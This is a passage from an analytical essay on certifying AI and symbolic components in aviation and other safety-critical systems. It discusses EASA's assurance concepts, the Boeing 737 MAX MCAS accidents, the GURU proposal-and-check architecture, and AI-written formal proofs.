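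EASA takes up that work in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft distinguishes a reasoning engine from a traditional rule-based program, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace it fully. The engine draws its own inferences, so EASA wants dedicated evidence, called "LKB assurance" (for logic- and knowledge-based). As with learning assurance, the evidence shifts from the code to the material behind it, in this case to whether the knowledge base is correct and complete. The blog also reports that EASA considers exhaustive verification impossible for both learning and reasoning systems because they have too many possible inputs. EASA aims for bounded uncertainty instead.

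The car's rulebook might count as correct if a traffic lawyer has confirmed each statement, and as complete if it also covers trams, ice-cream vans and flooded roads. Nobody can prove that the rulebook is complete, just as no manufacturer can list every background that a camera will see.

Europe's first proposed AI rules for aviation cover only supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA will later extend them to reinforcement learning and to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard covers only supervised learning. A manufacturer that wants to put a reasoning engine in an aircraft therefore has less guidance than one with a supervised network at the same assurance level.

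Under EASA's classification, premise 3 is true of hand-written rules, which manufacturers can approve under DO-178C as they always have. It isn't established for what AI researchers usually mean by symbolic AI.

### A simple rule with the wrong requirements

Simple hand-written rules can also be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a function with a short rule, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.26 seconds, or 2.5 degrees in all. If the pilots reversed this movement with their trim switches, MCAS could start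 again five seconds after they stopped.

MCAS, an automatic flight-control rule on the Boeing 737 MAX, used only one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. Investigators found that MCAS had worked as Boeing designed it.

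The mistake came much earlier, in the safety assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in September 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The company's simulator tests didn't include the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed the design to rely on one sensor.

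Boeing also changed the rule during development. The early version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high. Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached different groups at the FAA in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise.

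MCAS was deterministic, and anyone who read its rule could predict what it would do with a sensor stuck at a high reading. A proof that the code matched its requirements would have succeeded. MCAS belonged with the braking rule in the two-by-two table, but it failed two of the conditions that make a simple part trustworthy, because its requirements were wrong and it had no independent measurement to check the one it acted on.

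The accidents are evidence against the idea that a symbolic form makes a part safe. They don't favour learned parts, since a neural network with the same sensor and the same mistaken assumption about pilots would have been no safer. They also matter for runtime assurance, because MCAS resembled a fallback in acting automatically and against the pilots' commands, and the danger was that it would act when it shouldn't. Engineers who put a rule like this in charge of a neural network need to check what happens when the rule's sensor is wrong.

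### The division of authority in GURU

In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues made one of the strongest recent cases for a symbolic layer. They work for MSBAI, a Los Angeles company that develops GURU, an early example of a system that separates proposals from decisions. They open by claiming that an AI "must never decide what counts as safe".

GURU's most developed use is the simulation of air flow around aircraft. A learned model proposes settings for the grid of small cells on which the simulation runs. A rules engine then checks the proposal against explicit requirements, such as matching units and an adequate grid, and blocks any proposal that fails even one. A conventional physics program runs the simulation, and the result counts only if the calculation settles on a stable answer. In one case the learned model assigned 0.90 confidence to its settings, but the physics program's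 calculation failed, which exposed the error.

To measure what each part contributed, the team removed the parts one at a time and generated grids for 312 aircraft surfaces. They scored the grids on boundary-layer capture, a measure of how well a grid represents the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's skin.

| Part removed | Boundary-layer capture |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Symbolic constraints | 85% |
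| Learned planning | 80% |
| Learned representations of the geometry | 75% |

The symbolic layer added 13 percentage points to the score, less than either of the two learned parts. The team ran this test on an older grid generator and hasn't repeated it on the current one. The score also measures the quality of an engineering product. A regulator would want to know how many dangerous actions got through with and without the rules, and the team didn't count those.

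The symbolic layer contributed little to GURU's largest published gain. With the old grid generator, 0.75% of simulations of unfamiliar aircraft reached a stable answer. A better conventional generator raised the share to 39%, and using machine learning to choose that generator's settings raised it to 74%.

The evidence is weakest for the applications where safety matters most. Grosvenor and colleagues propose the same division of authority for a small nuclear reactor, with a physics check that rejects any command predicted to exceed a temperature or reactivity limit, but they describe that check as a research target. In their simulations of several aircraft flying together, the controller tries to keep the aircraft separated, but no verified rule enforces the separation yet.

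The component that makes the final decision in GURU is often a large numerical program, which is symbolic only in the broadest sense. Engineers trust such programs mainly because their results match measurements. For a test reactor called HTR-10, the neutron simulation gave a multiplication factor (the average number of new fissions each fission causes) of 1.01369, against a measured 1.01310. Nobody reads the whole program before relying on that result. The program's advantage over a network is that its equations come from established physics, which gives engineers a reason to expect good answers between the measured cases. But the comparison with measurements is the same kind of evidence EASA asks for when certifying a trained model.

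### Does official guidance require the pattern?

Grosvenor and colleagues write in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". If that were right, it would strongly support the argument from certification. They are more careful in their introduction, where they say that the texts range from a presidential memorandum to research literature and "are not one certification regime".

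Their own descriptions of the texts don't support "requires" either:

- **Nuclear power.** The two documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission are an assessment of gaps in existing rules, which expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, and a proposed rule for microreactors. Neither is a rule in force.
- **National security.** A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under rigorous testing. A design could have all four qualities without a symbolic layer.
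- **Air traffic.** The FAA introduced an AI system for managing airspace in September 2026, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. That divides authority between software and people, not between learned and symbolic software.
- **Aircraft.** The FAA's document is a roadmap, EASA's are concept papers, and the SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft.

Grosvenor and colleagues also write that the aviation and space texts all place a learned component behind an independent monitor, bound it with hard constraints and keep a human involved. That is a fair description of the research on runtime assurance, but it fits EASA's framework less well, since learning assurance consists mainly of evidence about the data, the training and the model. EASA's draft also describes a highest level of automation with no human involved. The FAA's agreement with Collins on the cruise-level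 network relied on test evidence and a pilot who makes the decision.

Grosvenor and colleagues reduce the texts to five requirements: a validated reference that determines the decision, an independent check on every consequential action, a way to handle unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty, a human who can override the system, and a documented life cycle. None of the five mentions symbols or rules. Their main objection to letting one AI model check another is that models trained on related data can share blind spots. This is a good argument for independence, and explicit rules are one way to get it.

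### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs of correctness have so far been too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer's software). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person per year, the 100,000 lines of the main protection software at Sizewell B would take 230 person-years.

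AI models have started to write the proofs. A person or a model first states in a formal language what the program must do, and the model then writes a proof that the program does it. A separate program, the proof checker, examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models unusually well because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. It is also small, so people can verify it thoroughly.

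Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage of this work, when Anthropic's coding agent completed many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude models had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to repair bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove the properties.

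The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look somewhat stronger than they are. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the library proofs cover narrower properties. One of them shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A braking program could be proved free of such crashes and still calculate the wrong distance. Even so, proofs for 123 libraries in one project would not have been feasible if each had cost as much as seL4's.

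Easier proofs help the case for symbolic components more than the case for learned ones. Engineers could verify larger hand-written programs, and so build a more capable verified fallback. astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines the lower-risk candidates for AI-assisted verification, a limit 23 times the size of seL4. A fallback that plans a route to the hard shoulder could fit within that limit. The detector that finds the hard shoulder wouldn't benefit much, because nobody can specify in pixels what a hard shoulder looks like, just as nobody can for a pedestrian.

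A proof could establish that a reasoning engine draws only conclusions that follow from its knowledge base. The car would still slow down beside the bus depot, because that conclusion follows. MCAS would also have passed this kind of check. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification, which people still have to get right.

Aviation's rules can probably accommodate AI-written proofs. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some tests. EASA wrote in September 2026 that software tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". A model that writes proofs fits that description if a trusted checker examines every proof, so a manufacturer would have to justify its confidence in the checker, not the model. A learned model could then help produce an aircraft program that contains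 no learned component.

### What people can do with an explicit rule

Defenders of symbolic components can reply that, whatever the size of a component, people can read its explicit rules, argue about them and correct them. A car's rulebook with 3,000 statements is too complex to predict in full, but at five minutes a statement, a traffic lawyer with no knowledge of programming could read all of it in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. Nobody could learn anything useful by reading 3,000 neural-network weights. The UK CAA draws the same contrast when it explains that machine-learning models can look like "unverifiable black boxes (unlike rule-based software)".

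MCAS supports this reply as well as the case against it. Once investigators knew the rule, they could explain its flaw in a few sentences, and the FAA could specify the repair just as plainly. Since November 2020, MCAS has had to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It may act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it may never move the tail so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column. If a network had learned to push the nose down at the wrong moments, retraining it might have changed every weight, and Boeing would have had to start the tests again.

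A readable rule helps only if the right people read it. The MCAS rule was short enough for anyone at the FAA to understand, but few people there had all of it, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Readers are also much better at spotting wrong statements than missing ones. The lawyer might read all 3,000 statements without noticing that none covers a flooded road.

Defenders of symbolic components have their strongest case where a rule settles a question of values. Sweden's transport administration could object to the 50% speeding margin in Tesla's system because the number was visible. A network trained on human drivers, many of whom speed, would learn to speed by some amount that nobody had chosen. Regulators could measure its speeding, but they would have no number to negotiate over until the manufacturer added one. The same applies to how hard a following car may assume it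 can brake, and to how many needless stops passengers should accept to avoid one collision. A manufacturer can make such choices explicit with a few lines of code around a learned driving system, without a reasoning engine.
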